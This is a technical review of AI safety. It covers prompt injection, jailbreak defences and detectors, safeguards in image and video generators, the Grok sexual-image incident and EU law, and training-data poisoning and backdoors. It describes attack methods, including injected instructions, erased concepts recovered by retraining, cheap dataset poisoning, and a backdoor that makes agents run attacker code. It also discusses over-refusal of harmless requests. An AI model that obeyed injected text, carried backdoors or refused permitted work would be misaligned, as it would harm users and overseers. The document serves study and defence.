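The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command.

A language model has no separation between instructions and data, because the same network processes all the tokens. A strict rule against following instructions in documents would not work, because users often ask the model to follow them, as in "do what my manager's e-mail says".

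In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues used planted text to attack several models, including GPT-4. Job applicants have since hidden white text in their CVs to get a better rating from automated screening, and some academics have hidden requests for praise in papers that an AI system might review.

Refusal training gives little protection against prompt injection, because many injected instructions ask for something that would be fine if the user had requested it, such as forwarding a file. The model has to work out who wants the file forwarded, and an attacker can falsely attribute the instruction to anyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, and advised them to focus on limiting the damage.

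### Do hallucinations and jailbreaks share one structure?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, propose that jailbreaks and hallucinations are two forms of one weakness. They describe a jailbreak as an attempt to minimise

L_adv = − log p(y* | x)

where y* is the harmful answer. For hallucination they use the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which determine how much each part j of the input contributes to output position i:

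L_hallu = Σᵢ [ − log Aᵢₜ + λ · Σⱼ≠ₜ log Aᵢⱼ ]

Minimising this loss shifts attention towards a chosen position t. The paper claims that the two losses converge to the same value when the model concentrates on its targets, and that their gradients point in similar directions.

The first claim does not follow from the stated assumptions. The proof sets the difference between the losses to zero and solves for the attention weights, which assumes the equality it is supposed to establish. If a model has 50,000 possible tokens and gives the target a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0, the target's probability is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 49,999), or about 31%, so L_adv is about 1.2. But L_hallu is 0 when all attention is on position t and λ vanishes fast enough, as the proof requires. If the target's score grows without limit, both losses approach zero, but so would many unrelated losses.

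The gradient claim requires a large λ, but the convergence claim requires λ to approach zero, so they describe different situations. L_hallu also does not measure whether an answer is false. Focusing on one part of the input could make an answer better or worse.

In experiments on two vision-language models with about 7 billion weights each, both losses fell over 80 steps of optimisation, which is expected because the optimiser was minimising them. The similarity between their gradients is more informative. It was above 0.93, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. However, both gradients pass through the same attention calculations, and the paper doesn't compare them with the gradient of an unrelated loss.

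A prompt designed to resist jailbreaks raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a test of visual illusions from 19.6% to 32.4%. Contrastive decoding, the method against hallucination that strengthens the influence of the picture, reduced a jailbreak's success rate on the same model from 82.2% to 30.6%. One of the two jailbreak defences was slightly more effective than contrastive decoding, and the other was less effective.

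Such effects could have separate causes. The defensive prompt tells the model to think before answering, which can also improve its judgment of a picture. Changing how a model generates text can disrupt an attack that depends on precise conditions. Jin and colleagues also did not measure how many harmless requests the altered models refused. Many hallucinations occur because the model lacks a fact, while a jailbreak is most dangerous when the model has the facts. The results are a reason to test defences against both hallucinations and jailbreaks, but they do not establish that the two share a single underlying structure.

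### Training beyond the opening words

Training on more refusals helps mainly against the forms of request included in the examples. Qi and colleagues instead trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This increased Dₖ at later positions in the reply and often made the models more robust to openings supplied by an attacker, optimised strings and repeated sampling. A separate training objective that kept the first few tokens from changing much reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

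*ShallowDefend* moves the decision earlier by having the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision, which determines how it answers. The trained and untrained models then differ throughout the assessment, and most near the decision, instead of in an apology. An attacker can still try to influence the assessment, since everything afterwards depends on it. *SafeThinker* (2026) adds a check that sorts requests by risk. It refuses high-risk requests, answers low-risk ones and examines uncertain ones more closely.

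Xu and colleagues suspect that o1-mini's robustness comes partly from reasoning about safety rules before answering. The model's developer also used filters and extensive outside testing, so the researchers' comparison cannot isolate the effect of that reasoning.

Training can also act on a model's internal representations rather than its words. In a method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name circuit breakers, the developer minimises

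a · max(0, cos(h(x₁), h₀(x₁))) + b · ‖h(x₂) − h₀(x₂)‖

Here h₀ and h are the activations before and after training, x₁ is text with harmful content, x₂ is harmless text, and a and b are weights. The first term makes the new activations for harmful text point away from the old ones. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. If the model starts to produce harmful content, its activations move away from those that would continue it, and the output often becomes incoherent.

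The method reacts to the harmful content itself, so it does not depend on how the attacker worded the request. It still has to learn to recognise that content from training examples, and it offers little protection against injected instructions to take ordinary actions.

### Ranking instructions and restricting agents

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to weigh instructions by their source. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a web page or tool output. They generated examples in which lower-ranking and higher-ranking instructions conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore the lower-ranking ones. This made the model considerably more resistant to attacks, including some kinds not used in training, but the model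 also refused some harmless requests.

The model learns the hierarchy from examples, so an attacker can look for forms of instruction that the examples missed. A more dependable approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can achieve. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in 2025, recommends that an agent working without human approval have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' e-mails and has access to private files could summarise them for its user, but it could not send anything out.

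Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in 2025, a system that enforces finer limits with ordinary software. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but cannot call any tools. The software records where each piece of data came from and checks the data against rules before every action. If a user asks for a summary of an e-mail, text in that e-mail cannot add a step that sends a file to somebody else.

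In a standard test of agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The guarantees cover the agent's actions and the flow of data but not the accuracy of the text, so a malicious e-mail can still cause a misleading summary. The protection also depends on correct rules. If the rules let the agent send files to any address in an e-mail, the software will allow an attacker's address too.

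### Detection as a hypothesis test

Classifiers that check a model's input or output can work alongside any of these methods. Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, treats such checks as statistical hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis H₀ is that a prompt is legitimate, and the alternative H₁ is that it tries to get round the model's safeguards. A detector calculates a number s from the prompt, called the test statistic, and decides as follows:

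accept H₁ if s > η, otherwise keep H₀

Lowering the threshold η makes the detector catch more malicious prompts but also raise more false alarms. Developers can set η using a collection of harmless prompts, for example by choosing the value that only 1% of their scores exceed.

Hypotheses in most statistical tests have an exact mathematical definition. Here a phrase search or a judge model determines what counts as harmful, so its mistakes affect the measured error rates.

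One simple test statistic is perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. Meaningless strings from an automated search have high perplexity, so a filter can detect them with little computation. A jailbreak in fluent prose may have lower perplexity than a harmless question full of spelling mistakes.

Sensitivity analysis measures how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes slightly. Gradient Cuff, a method that Chen helped to develop, starts with the share of answers that are not refusals:

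f(x) = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ Jᵢ

The system generates N answers to the prompt x, and Jᵢ is 1 if answer i is a refusal and 0 otherwise. (Chen's text assigns 1 to a successful jailbreak, which would reverse the meaning of the formula.) If f is below 0.5, the model refuses most of the time, and the detector flags the prompt. Otherwise, the detector adds small random perturbations to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens to estimate how steeply f changes. It flags the prompt if the slope exceeds the threshold.

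Suppose f is 0.9 for both a malicious prompt and a harmless one. After a random change of size 0.02, f falls to 0.3 for the malicious prompt and 0.88 for the harmless one. The slopes are 0.6/0.02 = 30 and 0.02/0.02 = 1, so a threshold of 10 separates the two prompts. The method does not need an exact gradient, which is useful because searching for refusal phrases does not provide one.

Chen tested this on Vicuna-7B, an open model based on Llama 2, with 100 ordinary prompts and 100 that contained strings from GCG, the gradient-based attack. For ordinary prompts, f stayed close to 1 under random changes. For the attack prompts, f was highest at the original prompt and fell quickly under random changes. GCG had tuned each string to overcome a refusal that the request would otherwise cause, and small changes undid that tuning. A jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story may be less fragile,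 but Chen plotted the difference only for GCG.

Estimating the slope takes many answers. With N answers per estimate and P random directions, the system generates N(P + 1) answers before it responds to the user, or 110 if both numbers are 10. Token Highlighter, another method that Chen helped to develop, avoids most of this work. It calculates

− log p(yₐ | x)

where yₐ is a fixed phrase of agreement, and uses the gradient to find the tokens in the prompt with the most influence on that probability. It then shrinks their embeddings and lets the model answer the weakened prompt. This method requires access to the weights, and it assumes that a successful attack works through an agreeable opening.

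In Chen's comparison of defences against six attacks on Vicuna-7B, these two methods gave, on average, the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving the quality of ordinary answers. Another defence, which compares the model's answers to several rewordings of a prompt, blocked more attacks but cut the quality score by more than half. Chen chose Vicuna because of its mediocre safety training, so the ranking may not hold for a model that resists most attacks without an added defence.

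### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 95% of malicious prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are malicious, and it catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

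95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

About ten out of eleven flagged prompts are therefore harmless. Catching every malicious prompt would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%, because harmless prompts far outnumber malicious ones. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.095%.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds with a single score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A product with millions of users can use only thresholds that produce very few false alarms, and two detectors with the same score may perform very differently at those thresholds. Tests with equal numbers of harmless and malicious prompts also hide the problem, because about 99% of this detector's alarms would be correct in such a test.

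A second, slower classifier that examines only the flagged prompts can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 90 malicious and 10 harmless prompts would remain, so 90% of the final alarms would be correct. In practice, the two classifiers are likely to flag the same harmless prompts, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, which reduces the benefit. The second check also lowers the share of malicious prompts caught from 95% to about 90%.

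### What the defences cost

Xu and colleagues compared five defences on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured each defence by its relative reduction in the attack success rate. The percentages below are averages over the 13 attacks, calculated from their detailed results, and the last two columns give the extra computation.

| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 | Extra tokens | Extra seconds |
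|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard, a separate model that screens the prompt | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 |
| Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads internal activations | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 |
| Aligner, a second model that rewrites the answer | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 |

The reminder helped Llama 3 much more than Mistral, presumably because it reinforces safety training that Mistral largely lacks. Hidden State Guard prevented at least 96% of otherwise successful attacks of 11 kinds. It did much worse against requests in other languages and attacks spread over several turns. On Mistral, it reduced the success rate of one multi-turn attack by 32%, which would lower it from 76% to only about 52%. All of these results come from fixed attacks, and an attacker who knows which defence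 is in place can often do better.

Llama Guard was quick but needed about 15 gigabytes of extra memory. Circuit breakers added almost no overhead during use, but the developer has to train every model separately. Most of the defences barely affected accuracy on mathematics and logic questions. These questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they do not test whether a defence makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

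Over-refusal of this kind needs its own tests. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers that screened the input and output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had trained the classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, mainly concerning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers lowered the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also increased refusals on a sample of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

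In January 2026, Anthropic described a two-stage version that needs less computation. A small probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. If all of those refusals were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were malicious and the system caught 95% of malicious prompts, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct, compared with one in eleven at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The refusal rate is low partly because the forbidden topics are narrow and few users ask about them. A classifier for a subject such as computer security would have to distinguish attackers from the many professionals who ask similar questions.

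## How generators are kept from making harmful images and videos

A diffusion model can only turn a prompt into a picture, so it can't answer a dangerous request with a refusal as a chatbot can. Developers therefore have to block harmful content by intervening in the training data, the prompt, the generator's weights, the sampling process or the finished picture.

### Before, during and after generation

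A developer can run a classifier over the training images and discard the sexual or violent ones. A generator trained on few such pictures draws them badly whatever the prompt, and a user cannot switch this protection off. But the classifier always misses some. If 60 million of two billion training images are explicit and the classifier misses 1% of them, the generator still trains on 600,000 explicit images.

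Filtering training data also removes harmless pictures. When OpenAI filtered the data for DALL-E 2 in 2022, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6%, so the company reweighted the remaining images to correct the imbalance. Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed so many pictures of people that the company relaxed it in version 2.1. A generator can also combine things it learned separately, so child-protection groups advise developers not to train one model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content.

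A prompt filter runs before generation, so it uses little compute. It may search for forbidden words or classify the whole request, but it cannot predict what the generator will produce. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues collected prompts with hardly any explicit wording and found that Stable Diffusion often turned them into nude, violent or otherwise disturbing images.

The same researchers proposed steering the picture away from such content while it forms. At each step, the system makes an additional prediction from a written description h of what to avoid, and subtracts its effect. In simplified form,

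ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)] − s · [ε(xₜ, h) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

The first two terms are ordinary classifier-free guidance, and s sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with one, and guidance combined these into 2.45. If the network predicts 0.6 from h and s is 5, the correction lowers the result to 2.45 − 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.45. The correction can suppress content that the prompt never mentioned, but only if h describes it, and it requires a third pass through the network at every step.

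A filter that checks the finished picture works however the user worded the prompt. The original Stable Diffusion included one that compared the picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 fixed concepts and blacked out the picture if any was too similar. Javier Rando and colleagues reconstructed the concepts in 2022 and found that they covered sexual content but not violence. Even a perfect nudity detector could not determine from the pixels whether the person shown exists or has consented. Setting an image filter's threshold also involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms, as it does for a text filter.

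### Training a generator to avoid a concept

Concept erasure changes the weights themselves, so it still works after somebody copies the model and deletes the filters. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It aims for a new distribution of pictures x in which those that show the concept c become less likely:

p_new(x) ∝ p₀(x) / p₀(c | x)^η

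Here p₀ is the original model's distribution, p₀(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, p₀(c | x) is proportional to p₀(x | c)/p₀(x). A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the slope of the log-probability, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The target for the new model is therefore

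ε_target = ε₀(xₜ, ∅) − η · [ε₀(xₜ, c) − ε₀(xₜ, ∅)]

and training minimises

E‖ε(xₜ, c) − ε_target‖²

where ε₀ is the original network, which stays fixed, and ε is the one in training. The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but with a minus sign in front. With predictions of 0.2 and 0.5 and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, a guidance weight of 7.5 then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 before. The prompt now pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to pull it closer.

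The original model supplies the training targets and the partly formed pictures, so the developer doesn't need to collect any forbidden images. Changing only the cross-attention weights, which connect words to parts of the picture, mainly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits removing an artist's style. Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers to remove nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

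Other methods redirect the concept towards a harmless substitute, called an anchor. *SELECT* (2025) expresses their common objective as

minimise D(f_new(c), f₀(a)) + λ · D(f_new(R), f₀(R))

where f is the model's behaviour, a is the anchor, R is a set of other concepts and D measures the difference between two behaviours. The first term makes the new model treat c as the old one treated a, and the second keeps everything in R unchanged. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, a later method by Gandikota and colleagues, solves a problem of this kind for the cross-attention weights in a single calculation.

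### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing one concept tends to affect similar ones because they share weights. Suppose an edit changes a single weight matrix so that the embedding c of the erased word produces the anchor's output. The smallest edit that achieves this also shifts the output for every other embedding c′, by a fraction

(c · c′) / (c · c)

of the shift for c. If the two embeddings have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.7, the output for the second word moves 70% as far. The term for R can prevent this for the concepts a developer thinks to include, but nobody can list everything that people may want to draw.

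*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark for the side effects of erasing concepts from generators, and found that erasure made them worse at drawing concepts it should not have affected. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most tests concentrate on how completely a method suppresses the target and rarely check whether the generator can still draw distinct things that look similar. For example, a generator that no longer produces nudity should still be able to draw a swimmer or a marble statue, but a model that had lost both abilities could get a perfect score on a test that only counts nude pictures.

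### Whether the knowledge is gone

A generator that fails to draw something when asked may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only have lost the connection between the word and the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) calls the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. An ordinary prompt cannot distinguish them, so the paper combines several probes. Some give the model part of a picture to complete, and others start denoising from an intermediate step instead of pure noise. If the model then produces the supposedly erased object, it must still have the information needed to draw it.

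Minh Pham and colleagues had already recovered erased concepts in 2023 without changing any weights. They searched for input embeddings that would make an edited model draw the missing concept, and succeeded against seven erasure methods. Since only the input had changed, the ability to draw the concept must have remained in the weights.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested the erasure methods ESD and UCE by training the edited models further. Objects erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 reappeared in high quality after minimal training, and the paper concludes that erasure often affects only surface behaviour. This evidence is weaker than Pham's, because a diffusion model can learn a completely new object from a handful of pictures. If the additional training includes pictures of the erased concept, a fast recovery may partly be new learning. A fairer comparison would train a model that had never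 seen the object and measure how much longer it took. Either way, once a model's weights are released, users can restore the concept with little training.

The gaps arise partly because ESD learns to avoid a concept through only a few words. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that a word such as "nudity" poorly represents the range of relevant images, so it adds reference images to the erasure process. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts, much as classifiers are trained against adversarial inputs, but it also works only with text. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that methods acting on attention still let a concept return through similar or adversarial prompts. The paper introduces a competing method that combines text and images, so its criticism is not an independent test. Its own method also needs independent testing.

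### Harmful requests to video generators

Many video generators have no comparable protection. Potter and colleagues gave the seven generators in their benchmark 780 harmful prompts in 13 risk categories. Some prompts made the harmful request directly, and others disguised it in harmless-sounding language. The "let through" columns below give the percentage of prompts that a generator did not refuse, and the "harmful" columns give the percentage of all prompts that led to a harmful video.

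| Generator | Direct: let through | Direct: harmful | Disguised: let through | Disguised: harmful | Average: let through | Average: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel | 19 | 8 | 54 | 11 | 37 | 10 |
| Luma | 58 | 19 | 92 | 14 | 75 | 17 |
| Pika | 95 | 52 | 100 | 28 | 97 | 40 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 100 | 34 | 100 | 14 | 100 | 24 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 100 | 46 | 100 | 21 | 100 | 33 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 100 | 46 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 33 |
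| CogVideoX-5B | 100 | 45 | 100 | 26 | 100 | 36 |

The last four generators have open weights, and none of them refused any prompts. Pika, a closed product, refused very few and produced harmful videos more often than any of the open ones.

Six of the seven generators produced harmful content less often when prompts were disguised. Potter and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capability, since a generator has to work out what a disguised prompt means before it can draw it. Better protection cannot explain the drop, because the four open models let every prompt through in both cases and the closed models let more through when the prompts were disguised. Potter and colleagues state that harm was consistently lower, but Nova Reel's rate rose from 8% to 11%. Its filter let more disguised prompts through, but the generator's poor understanding offset most of the effect, as the share of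 those prompts that produced harmful videos was about 20%, compared with 42% for undisguised prompts that passed the filter.

If the explanation is right, generators that understand language better will produce more harmful videos from disguised prompts unless their filters improve too. Some disguised prompts may also have produced harmless videos even though the generator understood them, which would lower the rate as well.

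### Harms that single frames do not show

A video can be harmful even if every frame looks acceptable. One frame may show a raised hand and a later frame may show a person on the floor, but only the movement between them shows an assault. Potter and colleagues call this a temporal risk. They also tested for content that can physically harm viewers, such as rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. An image filter that examines each frame separately could miss both.

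The benchmark's own judge, GPT-4o, has a similar limitation. It agreed with human annotators 86% of the time, but it graded only ten frames from each video, which can be too few to follow rapid flashing even though every video lasted less than ten seconds. Accessibility guidelines warn against more than three flashes per second. Each flash has a bright and a dark phase, so following them requires more than six frames per second, and ten frames from a five-second clip give only two. The benchmark's figures for flashing are therefore uncertain, although Potter and colleagues found every generator unsafe in the physical-harm category as a whole. Measuring brightness in every frame would be a better test for flashing, while recognizing an assault requires a model that understands the order of events.

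### Grok and pictures of real people

The largest known incident involved a hosted service. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Grok posted the results on X. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women.

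The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images, used AI to help classify 12,995 of them as sexualised, and extrapolated to the full set. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes that the sexualised category included images of people in underwear or swimwear. The definition did not depend on consent, so the estimate does not measure how many images were made without it.

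The organisation also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That figure corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, and the classifier's mistakes could cause a larger error.

X first restricted image editing to paying subscribers, but Thubron reported in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (2026) that this stopped only free users who made their requests in public replies. In mid-January the company announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block such images in countries where they are illegal. The Verge found that free accounts in Britain could still produce these images, often after rewording the request.

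Reuters obtained sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). The prompts thus gave Grok information about consent that images alone do not show. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website.

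Masnick and Bode (2026) report that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and that xAI, which faces lawsuits over such images, has sued one of its users. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in November that more plaintiffs have alleged that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children. According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

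Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, said in October 2026 that it had yet to decide whether X had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate image creation in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. After talks with the regulator, SpaceXAI still blocked images of real people in revealing clothing in that service, and later stopped users with British internet addresses from generating or viewing pornography.

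### The European ban

The European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as planned. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

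The wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats developers and users differently. A developer breaks the law by releasing a system intended for such material. A developer also breaks the law by releasing a system without reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent such material, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

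The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. It also excludes from the ban realistic pictures of partly nude people that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry over Grok may therefore be allowed under the ban, although other laws may cover them.

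Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the law. The Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

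In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) questions whether Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and the Commission's investigation of X was still open when the ban took effect. This is a fair criticism of how the EU has handled Grok, but those duties apply only to very large platforms. They do not cover the developer of a small undressing website, whom the new ban covers directly.

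### Open weights and hosted services

A company that hosts a generator can apply protections at every stage. It can also suspend users who misuse the system and fix a gap in its filters for everyone at once. If it publishes the weights, users can delete the prompt filter and the final check, which are separate programs, and switch off any safety guidance. The effects of data filtering and concept erasure remain in the weights, but further training can reverse much of them, and the company cannot recall copies that users have downloaded.

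Such changes are common. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators adapted to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women.

Open weights also have advantages. Because Rando and colleagues could inspect Stable Diffusion's filter, they discovered that it ignored violence. Outside researchers were able to retrain ESD and UCE models only because they had the weights. A medical illustrator or a painter of nudes can work without being blocked by a filter designed for other people, and can keep their prompts private.

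The owner of a hosted generator may not use the available controls. Grok's developer controlled the whole service, but according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, its safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Pika's results also show that a closed product can be less safe than open ones. Still, the argument for hosting is stronger for sexual images of real people than for most other content. Whether such an image is abusive depends on who it shows and whether that person agreed, and no change to the model's weights can settle that in advance. A hosted service can at least require evidence of consent or refuse to edit photographs of people.

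The EU's ban does not exempt open models. The preamble says that the corrective measures expected of a developer should take account of how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example. Neither the article nor the preamble defines a "significant technical modification". Deleting a few lines of filter code does not seem significant. Retraining the weights to restore an erased concept might be, even if it takes little time.

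## How training data can plant behaviour or leak out

Most of a foundation model's training data comes from people its developer does not know. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to add material that teaches the model a hidden behaviour. There is also a risk to people whose writing or photographs are in the data, because users may be able to make the model reproduce that material.

### Getting poison into web-scale data

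Many image datasets are only lists of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some of the linked domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users downloaded. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have used this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

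For text, an attacker can write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a language model's training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In a recent crawl, 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, roughly 6,000 of which would have comments. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate doesn't account for any that moderators or spam filters would remove.

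The same analysis ruled out online advertisements, because the crawler does not keep their text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### Why a rare trigger works

Suppose n poisoned documents contain a trigger phrase, always followed by the same behaviour, and m clean documents contain the phrase followed by something else. In this simplified case, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the behaviour a probability of

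n / (n + m)

after the trigger. If the phrase occurs in one clean document in a million, a collection of 100 million documents has 100 clean examples, and 250 poisoned ones bring the probability to 71%. In a collection of a billion documents, it falls to 20%. But if the phrase never occurs in clean text, m is 0 and the probability is 100% however large the collection is. Nothing in the clean data teaches the model to respond differently, and the model behaves normally whenever the phrase is absent.

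This calculation gives the behaviour training favours, but not how many examples a model needs to learn it. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, the attack would become harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to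 each model's training data. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

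The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate.

Producing gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The company believes attackers were already limited mainly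 by getting any text into the training data, since someone who controls one page can make it longer.

### Backdoors that lead to actions

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more harmful planted behaviour, which was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer.

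When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and two further stages of post-training. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on one company's machines. The largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger. The average rate per attempt could be as low as about 8%, but an attacker needs only one success. When the trigger was instead a rare string planted in material the agent reads, the figure was 10.5%.

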